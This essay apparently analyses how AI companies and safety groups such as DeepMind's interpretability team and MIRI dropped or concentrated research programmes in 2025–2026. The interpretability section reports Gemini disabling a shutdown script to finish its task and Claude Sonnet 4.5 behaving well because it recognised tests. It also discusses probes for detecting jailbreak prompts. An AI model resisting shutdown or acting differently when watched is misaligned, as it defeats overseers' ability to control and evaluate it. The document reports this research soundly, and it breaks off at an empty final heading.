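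A fair measure of the improvement would test Llama 4 Maverick, Muse Spark and Muse Wonder on the same version of one independent index. Index publishers replace old tests with harder ones, so scores from 2025 and 2026 may differ for reasons unrelated to the models. The headline results from Meta's launches can't be compared because they come from different tests. For Llama 4, Meta promoted the leaderboard score of a special version, and for Muse Spark it reported 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions.

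Comparisons with rivals at the time of each release are more useful. On HealthBench Hard, a test of medical answers, Muse Spark scored 42.8%, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and far above the leading models from Anthropic and Google, according to Fortune (2026). Health was probably Muse Spark's strongest subject, because Meta had worked with more than 1,000 physicians on the training data for it. When Muse Wonder came out, Wang called it competitive with the best models available, but Griffin (2026) noted in *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* that outside testing had not yet confirmed the company's claims.

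Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) reports that the later Muse Ember, a small, cheap model, scored 36 in November 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an outside measure that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 also scored 36, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 28. Meta estimated that Ember cost $0.14 per task on the index, about a third of what Haiku cost. These figures are good evidence that Meta could again compete in small models, but they don't measure its progress since Llama 4 and provide little evidence about its largest models.

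### New direction, new staff or more money

Meta changed its methods, staff and budget at about the same time. It planned to spend $64–72 billion on data centres in 2025, compared with total capital spending of $28 billion in 2023. Any of these changes could have improved the models, so the recovery is weak evidence that restarting itself helps.

More processors alone were probably not enough. Meta was already spending heavily when it built Llama 4, and Behemoth disappointed despite a very large training run. If Meta's efficiency comparison is accurate, the new recipe would have produced a better model even on the old budget. Money still helped produce that recipe by paying for the experiments and the people who designed them.

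Muse Wonder depended more on scale. Meta compared it with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks that neither model's post-training had targeted. The more powerful version of Wonder did better on these tasks than its score on the targeted ones predicted, which Meta attributed to a larger, stronger base model. Wonder is also more expensive to run than the Spark models. A laboratory with the same methods and a smaller budget might have matched Muse Spark but not Muse Wonder.

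We can't separate the effect of the new direction from that of the new staff. Reasoning was the most obvious gap in Llama 4, and several of the people Meta hired had built reasoning models elsewhere. We would need to see what the old team could have done with nine months and permission to start again, or what the newcomers could have done with Behemoth, but Meta tried neither.

There is a good case that the restart rescued a failing programme. Behemoth had missed its dates, the people working on it doubted it was worth releasing, and Meta lacked a type of model that its main competitors already sold. Behemoth's pretraining cost was sunk, and continuing would have used processors and staff that could do more valuable work. Nine months later Meta had a respectable model, which it quickly improved on.

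The opposing view is that Meta relied on its money to recover. Its stake in Scale AI alone cost about 130 times the estimated cost of Behemoth's pretraining, although not all of that is lost, because Meta still owns the stake and could sell it. Meta also went a year without a new model, reorganised repeatedly and cut hundreds of jobs. A company without Meta's advertising income could not have sustained this while its models were behind.

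The first argument is convincing about the decision to stop work on Behemoth, which would have been sensible at almost any budget, but much less so about how Meta replaced it. A cheaper restart, with fewer famous hires and more of the existing team, might have worked nearly as well, and other managers cannot tell from Meta's experience whether it would have.

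## OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft concentrate on fewer models

After Llama 4 disappointed, Meta rebuilt its training methods. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft instead moved staff and compute to a few large general models, and closed or shrank other projects that had not necessarily failed. The main loss from this kind of change is the work that stops on those other projects.

### The code red at OpenAI

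On 1 December 2025 Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Red is the company's highest level of urgency, above orange and yellow, according to Jacobs in *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT*. Google had released Gemini 3 the month before, and it beat OpenAI's models on several industry tests. Google reported that Gemini's monthly users had risen from 450 million in July to 650 million in October.

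Castanet's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares 'code red' to improve ChatGPT* reported that Altman postponed work on advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. He encouraged people from other teams to transfer temporarily to ChatGPT, and arranged a daily call for those responsible for it. He wanted the chatbot to be faster and more reliable, adapt better to each user, and answer a wider range of questions.

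Temporary transfers let a company change priorities with fairly little disruption, because people can return to their previous work before their old skills fade. OpenAI had done this before. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company declared a code red whenever it wanted to focus its efforts on one topic.

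OpenAI apparently meant its code red to be short. According to Dr. Web's German news article *OpenAI in der Krise*, side projects would stop for eight weeks and the code red would end after an update in January. The article lists OpenAI's video generator, Sora, among the frozen projects. But OpenAI announced a large deal with Disney for Sora the same month the code red began, so the freeze can't have been complete.

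In mid-March 2026, fifteen weeks after the memo, OpenAI's managers were still using the phrase "code red", or using it again. Particle.news' *OpenAI Signals 'Code Red' Pivot as xAI Enters Musk-Led Rebuild* reports that Fidji Simo, who ran the company's products, told staff they were in a code red over coding tools and business software.

It is hard to tell how much the original code red achieved. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-5.4 in March. According to Fortune (2026), it said that individual claims in GPT-5.4's answers were 33% less likely to be false than those in GPT-5.2's. Altman had asked for this sort of improvement, but OpenAI would have been working on its next models anyway. GPT-5.2 came out so soon after the memo that the memo can have had very little effect on it.

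The choice of priority looks more doubtful in hindsight. In August 2026 Altman admitted to *TIME* that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be in product direction and pretraining research. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview and its accompanying article, adds that ChatGPT's rapid growth had led the company to neglect coding and business customers, where Anthropic was winning. If so, OpenAI used the code red to move people to what was already its strongest product, and had to change priorities again within four months.

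### Competing for compute credits

Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to senior executives for compute credits, an allowance of processor time, before they can start a project. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that in recent months executives had often refused requests from researchers who did not work on language models, or granted too little to test their ideas. The article, which The Irish Times reprinted as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, drew on accounts from ten current and former employees.

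Giving a project too little compute can be more wasteful than giving it none. Suppose ten projects each need 1,000 processor-hours to reach a clear result, and the company has 6,000 available. If it gives each project 600, it uses all the compute and learns very little. If it gives six projects the full 1,000 and turns down four, it gets six results, and the other four teams know to look for other work.

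The teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected, and OpenAI wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the year. One former senior employee said researchers outside the main projects felt like second-class citizens.

Jerry Tworek's departure is the clearest case of someone leaving over resources. He had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models and left in January after seven years. He wanted to study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki thought the existing type of language model was more promising than Tworek's approach, so his refusal was partly a scientific judgement, and he may have been right.

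The Financial Times links two other departures to the new priorities, but neither seems to have been mainly about compute. Andrea Vallone, who led research on model policy, joined Anthropic. People familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT. The economist Tom Cunningham suggested his team was drifting from impartial research towards work that promoted the company.

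Chen rejected the newspaper's description. He said that long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's compute and investment, and that it included hundreds of projects proposed by researchers. His account and the employees' could both be true. For example, if research got 60% of the compute and language models got 95% of that, Chen would be correct, but everyone studying anything else would be sharing 3% of the total.

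OpenAI staff also disagreed about which teams had too little compute. Researchers there can see how many chips each group has on an internal dashboard, according to the Wall Street Journal report *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026). Some were surprised by how much the Sora team received, since video brought in little money and did not improve the language models. A video model needs so much compute that the same allocation might look generous to a language researcher and inadequate to the team training the model.

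### The closure of Sora

OpenAI first showed Sora publicly in February 2024 and launched a separate app for it in September 2025. The app soon reached about a million users worldwide, but its growth had stopped by the end of the year, and it later fell below 500,000 users. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down. The app and website closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the closing date for the API, which let other companies' software use Sora.

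OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, blamed a lack of compute, according to The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership*. The company was about to finish a new language model, code-named Spud, and needed processors for the coding and business products that would run on it. Sora's researchers had been preparing to train a new video model for ChatGPT, but OpenAI cancelled the run when it worked out what the training would cost. This was a good time to stop, because the company lost the preparation but none of the compute for the run.

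Estimates of Sora's cost differ greatly. A person familiar with the matter told Jin and Toonkel that it lost about $1 million a day. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day on making users' videos. Revenue can't plausibly explain the difference, because Sora would have had to earn $14 million a day. The lower figure comes to about $365 million a year, less than 1% of the $50 billion OpenAI had committed to compute for 2026, and the higher one to $5.5 billion, or 11%. Closing Sora might have made a large difference to OpenAI's other work or hardly any, depending on which estimate is more accurate.

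A shortage of compute was probably not OpenAI's only reason for closing Sora. The Decoder attributes the closure mainly to the app's failure to keep its users, and notes that Sora also faced copyright disputes and cheaper Chinese competitors. OpenAI would have been less likely to close a popular product, however much compute it used.

Closing Sora also disrupted Disney's plans. Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters for use in Sora, and it expected to start using a business version of the tool that spring. Many of its executives learned of the closure less than an hour before the announcement. Heath (2026) notes in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* that OpenAI had published an update to Sora's content policies only the day before the announcement. Disney then dropped the investment. OpenAI did not lose $1 billion outright, since Disney would have received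 a stake in return, but other companies now have a reason to be wary of building on OpenAI's less important products.

OpenAI kept the Sora research team. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the team would continue studying world simulation to help develop robots. In world simulation, a model learns to predict how physical surroundings behave. More of the Sora work carried over as a result, because a video model also has to learn something about how objects move. But Bill Peebles, who had led Sora, left within a few months.

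智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), a Chinese news report, counts at least 11 executives and project leaders who left OpenAI between April and mid-July. Peebles and Kevin Weil, the head of OpenAI for Science, both came from areas that the company had cut back. But the total also includes Simo, who left because of her health, and three people who ran OpenAI's data-centre project, which was not a low priority. The total therefore overstates how many people left because of the change in priorities.

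### Leaving robotics twice

In November 2026 OpenAI disbanded its robotics team. The researchers joined the main research group under Chen, and the applications and hardware staff joined the product organisation under Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The change seems to have come suddenly. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, found the company's booth empty at a large robotics conference in Texas that week.

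OpenAI said it was trying to speed up its work on robots. At the start of the year its researchers had assumed the best approach was to build on models such as Sora. They had since found that general models, including GPT-6 Astra, could control robots directly, so a separate team no longer seemed necessary. Money may have mattered too, since OpenAI had reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

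OpenAI moved Sora's researchers to world simulation in March because it expected their work to help with robots. By November it preferred a different approach. The researchers' work may still prove useful, but they had to deal with two changes of priority in eight months.

OpenAI closed an earlier robotics team in 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, later explained that there was too little data from robots and that other methods offered a more efficient path to human-level AI. OpenAI concentrated on language models, and the decision worked out unusually well, leading to ChatGPT in 2022.

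Because of its earlier exit from robotics, OpenAI had to build a new team when it became interested in robots again in 2024. It also formed a partnership with Figure, a start-up that makes humanoid robots, but Figure ended the partnership after about a year to develop its own AI. In 2026 OpenAI still planned to show its own humanoid robot the following year, so it had more reason to keep its specialists.

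OpenAI left robotics in 2020 because it judged the field too difficult to be worth pursuing for the time being, and in 2026 because it decided that its general models would solve much of the problem. Whether the second judgement is right depends on how well those models work outside demonstrations. Researchers have had surprisingly good results from connecting Astra to robots, but only on some tasks. If progress stalls, OpenAI will need people who understand motors and sensors, and it can find them more easily if they still work for the company.

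### Amazon's single frontier model

Amazon began with a much broader approach. In 2023 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, pushed the company to compete at the front of AI research, and it set up six new research groups. The groups, led by Rohit Prasad, built Nova, a family of models for text, images and video. Amazon announced four more Nova models on 2 December 2025.

Less than eight months later, Amazon was winding down most of the Nova family. Prasad had left in December, and Peter DeSantis, who already ran the company's chip and quantum computing work, took over in January. He moved engineers and compute to Frontier Model Research, a group led by the robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel that was building one large new model. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) lists Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas among the models that Amazon was giving up.

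Amazon's engineers described these models as "KTLO", for "keep the lights on", according to Mint's summary of a Business Insider report. The models still ran for existing customers, but nobody was developing them. This was easier on customers than the closure of Sora, because they could move when it suited them. However, Amazon had to keep paying for servers and support. The company kept developing a few Nova products, including a speech model and a service for customising models.

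In July 2026 Amazon also laid off staff in its AI organisation and closed AGI Lab, a research group it had formed in 2024 by hiring most of the founders of the start-up Adept. The lab's leader, David Luan, had already left in February. According to a news story reposted on a forum as *OpenAI has ChatGPT, Anthropic has Claude, Google has Gemini*, 80 people worked at the San Francisco site that Amazon closed.

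Frontier Model Research had started as a longer-term project inside the organisation that DeSantis was cutting back. If Prasad had put everything into Nova in 2024, his successor might have had nothing to switch to. Similarly, Los Alamos already had a small implosion group when the plutonium gun failed. By closing AGI Lab and concentrating on one model, Amazon made it less likely that it would have such a group the next time it needs to change direction.

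Amazon released the model as Ergo at its re:Invent conference in early December 2026. It has open weights and 1.1 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 55 billion at a time. Amazon reported a score of 74.2% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. According to PCQuest's *AWS re:Invent 2026*, this put Ergo ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model.

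Ergo did less well on Amazon's internal tests, which use private data that the company kept out of training. DeSantis said that Ergo did better on them than the other open-weight models but worse than the latest closed ones, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent*. Valora Analitik's *AWS amplía su alianza con OpenAI y presenta el modelo Ergo* (2026) gives figures for one coding test that Amazon ran itself. Ergo solved 65.4% of the tasks and Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%, but Opus took about 3.5 times as long and cost about ten times as much per task, or nearly eight times as much per solved task.

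Ergo is therefore a cheap, fast model for tasks of low or medium difficulty, a more modest product than Jassy wanted in 2023. Forrester analyst Mike Gualtieri said the model kept Amazon in the competition but "doesn't leapfrog anyone" (Herrera, 2026, *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*). All the scores come from Amazon, so they need independent confirmation.

Concentrating on fewer models probably helped Amazon finish Ergo on time, though the group had been working on it before the July cuts. Amazon also took less risk than a company that sells only its own models. Its cloud customers can use models from OpenAI and Chinese developers through the same service, so Amazon could still have sold access to those if Ergo had failed.

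### Microsoft's AI Frontiers group

AI Frontiers was a group of about 50 people in Microsoft Research. John Langford and several colleagues organised it in 2023 to concentrate their efforts, after ChatGPT convinced them that a lone researcher with a clever idea could no longer move fast enough. It built AutoGen, which coordinates several AI agents, and Fara, an agent that operates a computer. Some members worked on more basic methods, such as a model design called the Full Bandwidth Transformer.

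In early September 2026 Microsoft moved the group into Microsoft AI, a much larger organisation that builds the company's own models. By 6 November, Langford had left and announced that the group was finished. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) writes that the leaders of Microsoft AI, who had come from the start-up Inflection, believed in scaling, or improving models mainly by making them bigger and refining their data. He felt that they did not want his group, and he could not get its ideas used or even taken seriously. He says the other founding leaders seem to have reached a similar conclusion about staying.

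This is Langford's side of a dispute with his new managers, who may see the merger and their own attitude to research differently. His account also includes reasonable grounds for what they did. He accepts that bigger models make better predictions, and that a business can forecast the returns from scaling far more easily than the returns from research. He also knew of at least four separate efforts inside Microsoft to build the software for producing models. Combining groups could have avoided much of that duplicated work.

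Langford's strongest argument against relying only on scale is that research can make scaling cheaper. He cites experiments at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which suggest that a variant of the Full Bandwidth Transformer might perform as well as a model twice its size. If this holds for the largest models, it could save a company like Microsoft billions of dollars. But the result is tentative, and Langford has an interest in it because the design came from his group.

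The group had already published the design, so Microsoft AI can still use it if its managers change their minds. They would find it harder to replace the people who know which versions failed and why, since researchers seldom publish that. If a reorganisation drives those people away, it loses much of the carry-over that might have justified combining the groups.

### What concentration gains and what it removes

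The best-documented losses at these three companies are departures and closures. Tworek, Peebles, Luan and Langford left, OpenAI cancelled a video model before training it, Disney withdrew its investment, and Amazon laid off researchers. The causes are not always clear, because people leave for several reasons at once and Sora was already losing users.

Claims about the discoveries that the companies may have lost are unproven. Tworek's work on continual learning might have produced an important advance or nothing at all, and so might whatever AGI Lab would have done next. Former employees have reason to value their own projects highly, and executives have reason to play down what they cancelled. Outsiders may learn more if these researchers succeed elsewhere, but they will hear less about ideas that nobody pursues further.

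The gains are not well documented either. In April 2026 OpenAI's annual revenue rate was $24 billion and Anthropic's was more than $30 billion, according to DT Next's *High-wire act*. By August, OpenAI's had reached about $40 billion and Anthropic's more than $65 billion, according to 爱范儿. OpenAI's sales grew quickly in the first months after it concentrated on coding and business tools, but Anthropic's grew faster. Demand was rising across the industry, and OpenAI also paused some training that summer for safety reasons, so the effect of its new priorities is hard to judge from these figures.

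A rough calculation can still help with the decision. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory spends 80% of its compute on its main model, which will take 12 months to finish, and 20% on alternatives. If it moves everything to the main model and the work speeds up in proportion, the model will take 9.6 months. If the main approach then proves inadequate, switching takes 6 months if an alternative is already under way and 18 months if the laboratory has to start one from nothing. Concentrating saves 2.4 months for certain but adds 12 if the laboratory has to switch, so it is faster on average only if the chance of switching is below 20%.

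If the alternatives use just 5% of the compute, closing them saves 0.6 months, and concentration is worthwhile only if the chance of switching is below 5%. Even this overstates the benefit of concentration, because doubling the processors on a project rarely halves the time it takes. On the other hand, the example leaves out the attention managers give to small projects. It also assumes that the laboratory must build the alternative itself, but a rich company can sometimes hire people who already have one, as Meta did.

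The case for closing a project is therefore much stronger when the project uses a lot of compute. Sora may have done so, at least on the Forbes estimate. AI Frontiers, a group of about 50 people that was often short of processors, almost certainly did not, so Microsoft AI could have let the group continue its research with very little delay to Microsoft AI's main models.

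## Changes of method in AI safety research groups

Langford's group at Microsoft ended after a change of management, but researchers also decide for themselves to give up methods. This happens fairly often in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI under human control, because nobody yet knows which methods will work. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its main line of research after testing it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, gave up a research programme after almost four years and later turned to policy. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months, and people familiar with its work say it never got the compute the company had promised.

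### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. When a language model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. People can rarely interpret a single number on its own, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to pull the concepts apart. It rewrites an activation x as a sum:

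x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed list of numbers as long as x, b is a constant list, and each f is a single number giving the strength of its d in this activation. The SAE learns the d's in training, which rewards a close match to x and penalises using many terms at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any one token. Researchers call the terms latents, and some of DeepMind's SAEs had about 131,000 of them. Researchers hoped that each latent would stand for one idea a person could name, such as a question mark or a threat.

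### The test on harmful requests

Nobody has a list of a language model's real concepts to check an SAE's latents against. The DeepMind team therefore tested whether SAEs were useful for a job people already cared about, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The detection had to work even when a prompt contained a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round a model's refusal to help. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025.

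Linear probes are a common tool for detecting harmful prompts. A linear probe multiplies each number in a model's activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high. Researchers set the weights using examples they have labelled as harmful or harmless. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe does the same with a few of the SAE's latents instead of the whole activation.

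The team expected the linear probe to perform better on prompts like those in its training data, because it can use all the information in the activation. They thought the SAE probe might perform better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

The probes were trained on activations from one layer of Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion parameters. The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the test set had 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some prompts contained harmful text but made a harmless request, such as putting the text into capitals.

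The score was the probability that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not properly separate the training examples. A probe using about 20 latents could, and it also worked on new prompts of the same kind. But it did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected it to do better.

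Part of the reason is that an SAE loses information. A linear probe that the team trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activation. With a score of about 0.95, it would rank one pair of prompts in twenty the wrong way round, instead of one in a thousand. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations reduced the loss only to 0.039.

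The SAEs did help the team find faults in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this before comparing the probes. The correction also helped the linear probe, so the comparison slightly understates how useful the SAEs were.

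### The decision to cut back

Smith and colleagues wrote that their result was disheartening but not enough to change direction. Other groups had also got poor results using SAEs to remove knowledge from a model or steer its behaviour. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs even at spotting faulty data. Two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind test, so the two results are not fully independent.

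The team reduced its fundamental research on SAEs but kept them as a tool. It planned to work instead on comparing models, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on reasoning models. It said it might return to SAEs if somebody made significant progress on their main faults. The researchers had decided beforehand that they would find it encouraging if SAEs beat the standard method or came close to it in a different way. They had not set a score at which they would stop, so their test was not quite a stopping rule.

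Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect SAE might have failed this test. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few concepts, and if so, a probe limited to a few latents would do badly however accurate the latents were. Another reader pointed out that the labels reflected a human idea of harm. An SAE might have captured the model's own, slightly different idea, which is what interpretability researchers should want to know.

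Smith and colleagues partly agreed, writing that in hindsight they were much less sure that even the best possible SAE should have won. Nanda, who leads the team, replied to Marks that he had changed his mind because of many disappointing results, not just this one. He also argued that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if they can't do it and a simpler method can.

The test is good evidence that SAEs make poor detectors, but much weaker evidence about whether they find a model's real concepts. The first finding was more useful to Nanda's team, which was deciding how to spend its researchers' time.

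Tom McGrath, of the interpretability company Goodfire, gave a reason to continue work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which is that they learn without labels and so can reveal things nobody thought to look for, whereas a linear probe finds only what its labels describe. Nanda agreed that using SAEs for discovery was still promising but was unsure whether this justified making them the centre of the field.

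### Pragmatic interpretability

At the start of December 2025, the team went further and gave up the goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda had signalled this in a September interview with Robert Wiblin, who reported that Nanda now thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

The team now starts with a problem that matters for safety and chooses a proxy task, meaning a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's chain of thought. They aim to know within two weeks whether an idea is working. If it isn't, they drop it or set one more deadline.

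The post also describes what the team lost by delaying tests of SAEs. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, judging progress mostly by how closely the sum matched the activation for a given number of active latents. A perfect match was unrealistic, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable. The researchers think that in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, which had drawn them to the method, they learned little about whether SAEs could deliver what they hoped for. They don't say how much staff time or compute the work took.

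Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 became the team's main example of the new approach. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on the existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector, a list of numbers representing awareness of being tested, from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The vector might also have contained something that caused bad behaviour, though DeepMind's researchers doubt this.

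In another case, Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The DeepMind team read its chain of thought and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that shutting down took priority, Gemini always complied, so they did not need to examine the model's internals.

Most of the team's skills carried over. Its researchers know how to manipulate activations and test competing explanations of a model's behaviour, which are both useful for the new problems. They also stayed among colleagues who already knew their work, so they probably faced only a small penalty of the kind Hill et al. found for distant moves.

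### The case for more ambitious research

Within days, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it much easier to tell what is actually happening, and that researchers were finding simpler and more faithful descriptions of parts of networks. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the two. It credits the pragmatists with grounding their work in real behaviour but argues that both sides miss something.

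Richard Ngo, replying to Google DeepMind's March post, thought its way of choosing projects would steer people away from the most important discoveries. He wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had invented them. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the post, answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

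*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later paper, criticises how researchers compare interpretability methods, which take extra effort, with methods that need no access to a model's internals. Researchers continue the work that wins this comparison, which may not be the work that improves understanding.

DeepMind's own post contains an example that supports the critics. A project supervised by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent this character. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project. DeepMind's team replies that Lindsey's group can explore in this way because it is among the first to see inside new models, where much remains to be found.

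Whether a short time limit makes sense depends on how quickly good ideas show promise. For example, suppose a team has 20 ideas, 2 of them good, and needs 26 weeks to explore each one fully. It could instead check each idea after two weeks and continue only with those that look promising. Assume 10% of the bad ideas pass this check by luck.

| Approach | Weeks of work | Good ideas found | Weeks per good idea |
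|---|---|---|---|
| Explore every idea fully | 520 | 2 | 260 |
| Two-week check, which 60% of good ideas pass | 112 | 1.2 | 93 |
| Two-week check, which 10% of good ideas pass | 88 | 0.2 | 440 |

The check saves time as long as more than about 18% of good ideas pass it. That seems likely for a new way to monitor a model, which a team can try out in days. It is much less likely for a theory of how networks store concepts. The DeepMind team accepts that part of the field should do curiosity-driven research, but its members disagree about how large a part.

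### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

Research published in 2026 has strengthened the case against the measures used to judge SAEs. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared SAEs for trained language models with SAEs for models with random parameters, and found similar scores in many settings. A random model has learned nothing, so a high score cannot by itself show that an SAE has found what a trained model learned. This supports the DeepMind team's view that it spent 2024 optimising the wrong measures.

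Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they already knew. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. This tests the original hope more directly than DeepMind's test did, but its relevance depends on how closely the artificial data resemble a real model's activations.

Researchers still use SAEs. DeepMind itself announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its public collection of SAEs, three weeks after publishing its pragmatic vision. SAEs and related methods have helped researchers extract a hidden goal from a model and discover that models plan ahead. In the discussion of DeepMind's March 2025 results, one commenter described SAEs as one of several ways to find patterns in unlabelled data, useful for suggesting explanations that researchers then test by other means. Marks largely agreed.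 *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which accompanied Kantamneni and colleagues' paper, leaves open the possibility that future SAEs will do better. The evidence so far supports continuing to use SAEs for exploration, but gives little reason to expect them to produce a complete list of a model's concepts.

### MIRI's new research directions

From 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) concentrated on agent foundations, the largely mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions. In 2017 it began exploring new research directions alongside this work. These involved much more engineering and, by MIRI's own later account, became its main focus.

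MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) described the aim of the new research as "deconfusion", which roughly means learning to think about a subject without constantly getting confused. It asked software engineers to join, but said that MIRI would now keep its results private by default. According to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), the research staff had grown by three since late 2017, and the institute expected to hire six to eight people by the end of 2019.

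In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported limited progress. The executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the new directions had "largely failed", because neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as the main effort. MIRI had expected to spend between $6.4 million and $7.4 million on all its work that year, so this is an upper limit on what the new directions cost.

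Soares described a loss of hope rather than a failed experiment. Deconfusion is hard to test because people can become less confused for years without producing anything others can measure. The policy of keeping research private made testing harder, because outside researchers couldn't point out flaws in work they hadn't seen. It also kept other groups from building on the results or learning from what had gone wrong.

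MIRI kept its work private because its staff worried that a better understanding of intelligence might also help people build dangerous systems sooner. An institute with this concern could still show its work to a few trusted outsiders and ask them in advance what they would expect to see after a year or two.

MIRI continued its older mathematical work throughout, so it still had a research programme when the new directions failed, much as Los Alamos still had its uranium gun when the plutonium gun failed. In 2020 MIRI named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public research of the year: Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames, and Infra-Bayesianism by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel.

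### MIRI's move to policy

MIRI spent almost four years on the new directions, then another three considering alternatives before it chose a new main strategy. In January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication were now its top priority. Not all of the three years was switching cost, because some research continued, but much of the leadership's effort went into finding a plan it believed in.

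MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained why the institute moved out of technical research. MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the alignment problem (how to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to a long halt in frontier AI development. The decision therefore depended as much on MIRI's view of the whole field and of politics as on its own results. Someone who thinks current safety methods can work, as the DeepMind team does, would have no reason to make the same change.

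MIRI's move from mathematics to politics was a much bigger change than DeepMind's move between interpretability projects. One reader of MIRI's announcement asked whether people it had probably hired for their technical knowledge could do work requiring such different skills. MIRI dealt with this partly by forming new teams for communications and technical governance, the study of how governments could monitor and control AI development. Malo Bourgon, previously the chief operating officer, became chief executive.

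The transition took up much of the first year. In December 2024 a member of MIRI's communications staff told the forum user Roko that the change was a large part of why the organisation had looked quieter in 2024 than in 2023. At the end of 2024 MIRI had enough money for about two more years, so it could start slowly. A group with six months of funding would have had to show donors results from its new work before its new teams were ready.

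MIRI kept a little alignment research, its view of the risks and its long-standing public reputation, which is probably more useful in communications than it was in engineering. Its stated principle of simply dropping any belief or strategy that turned out to be wrong also made the decision easier. Three years passed between strategies, which suggests that finding a replacement was harder than dropping the old one.

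### The promise to the Superalignment team

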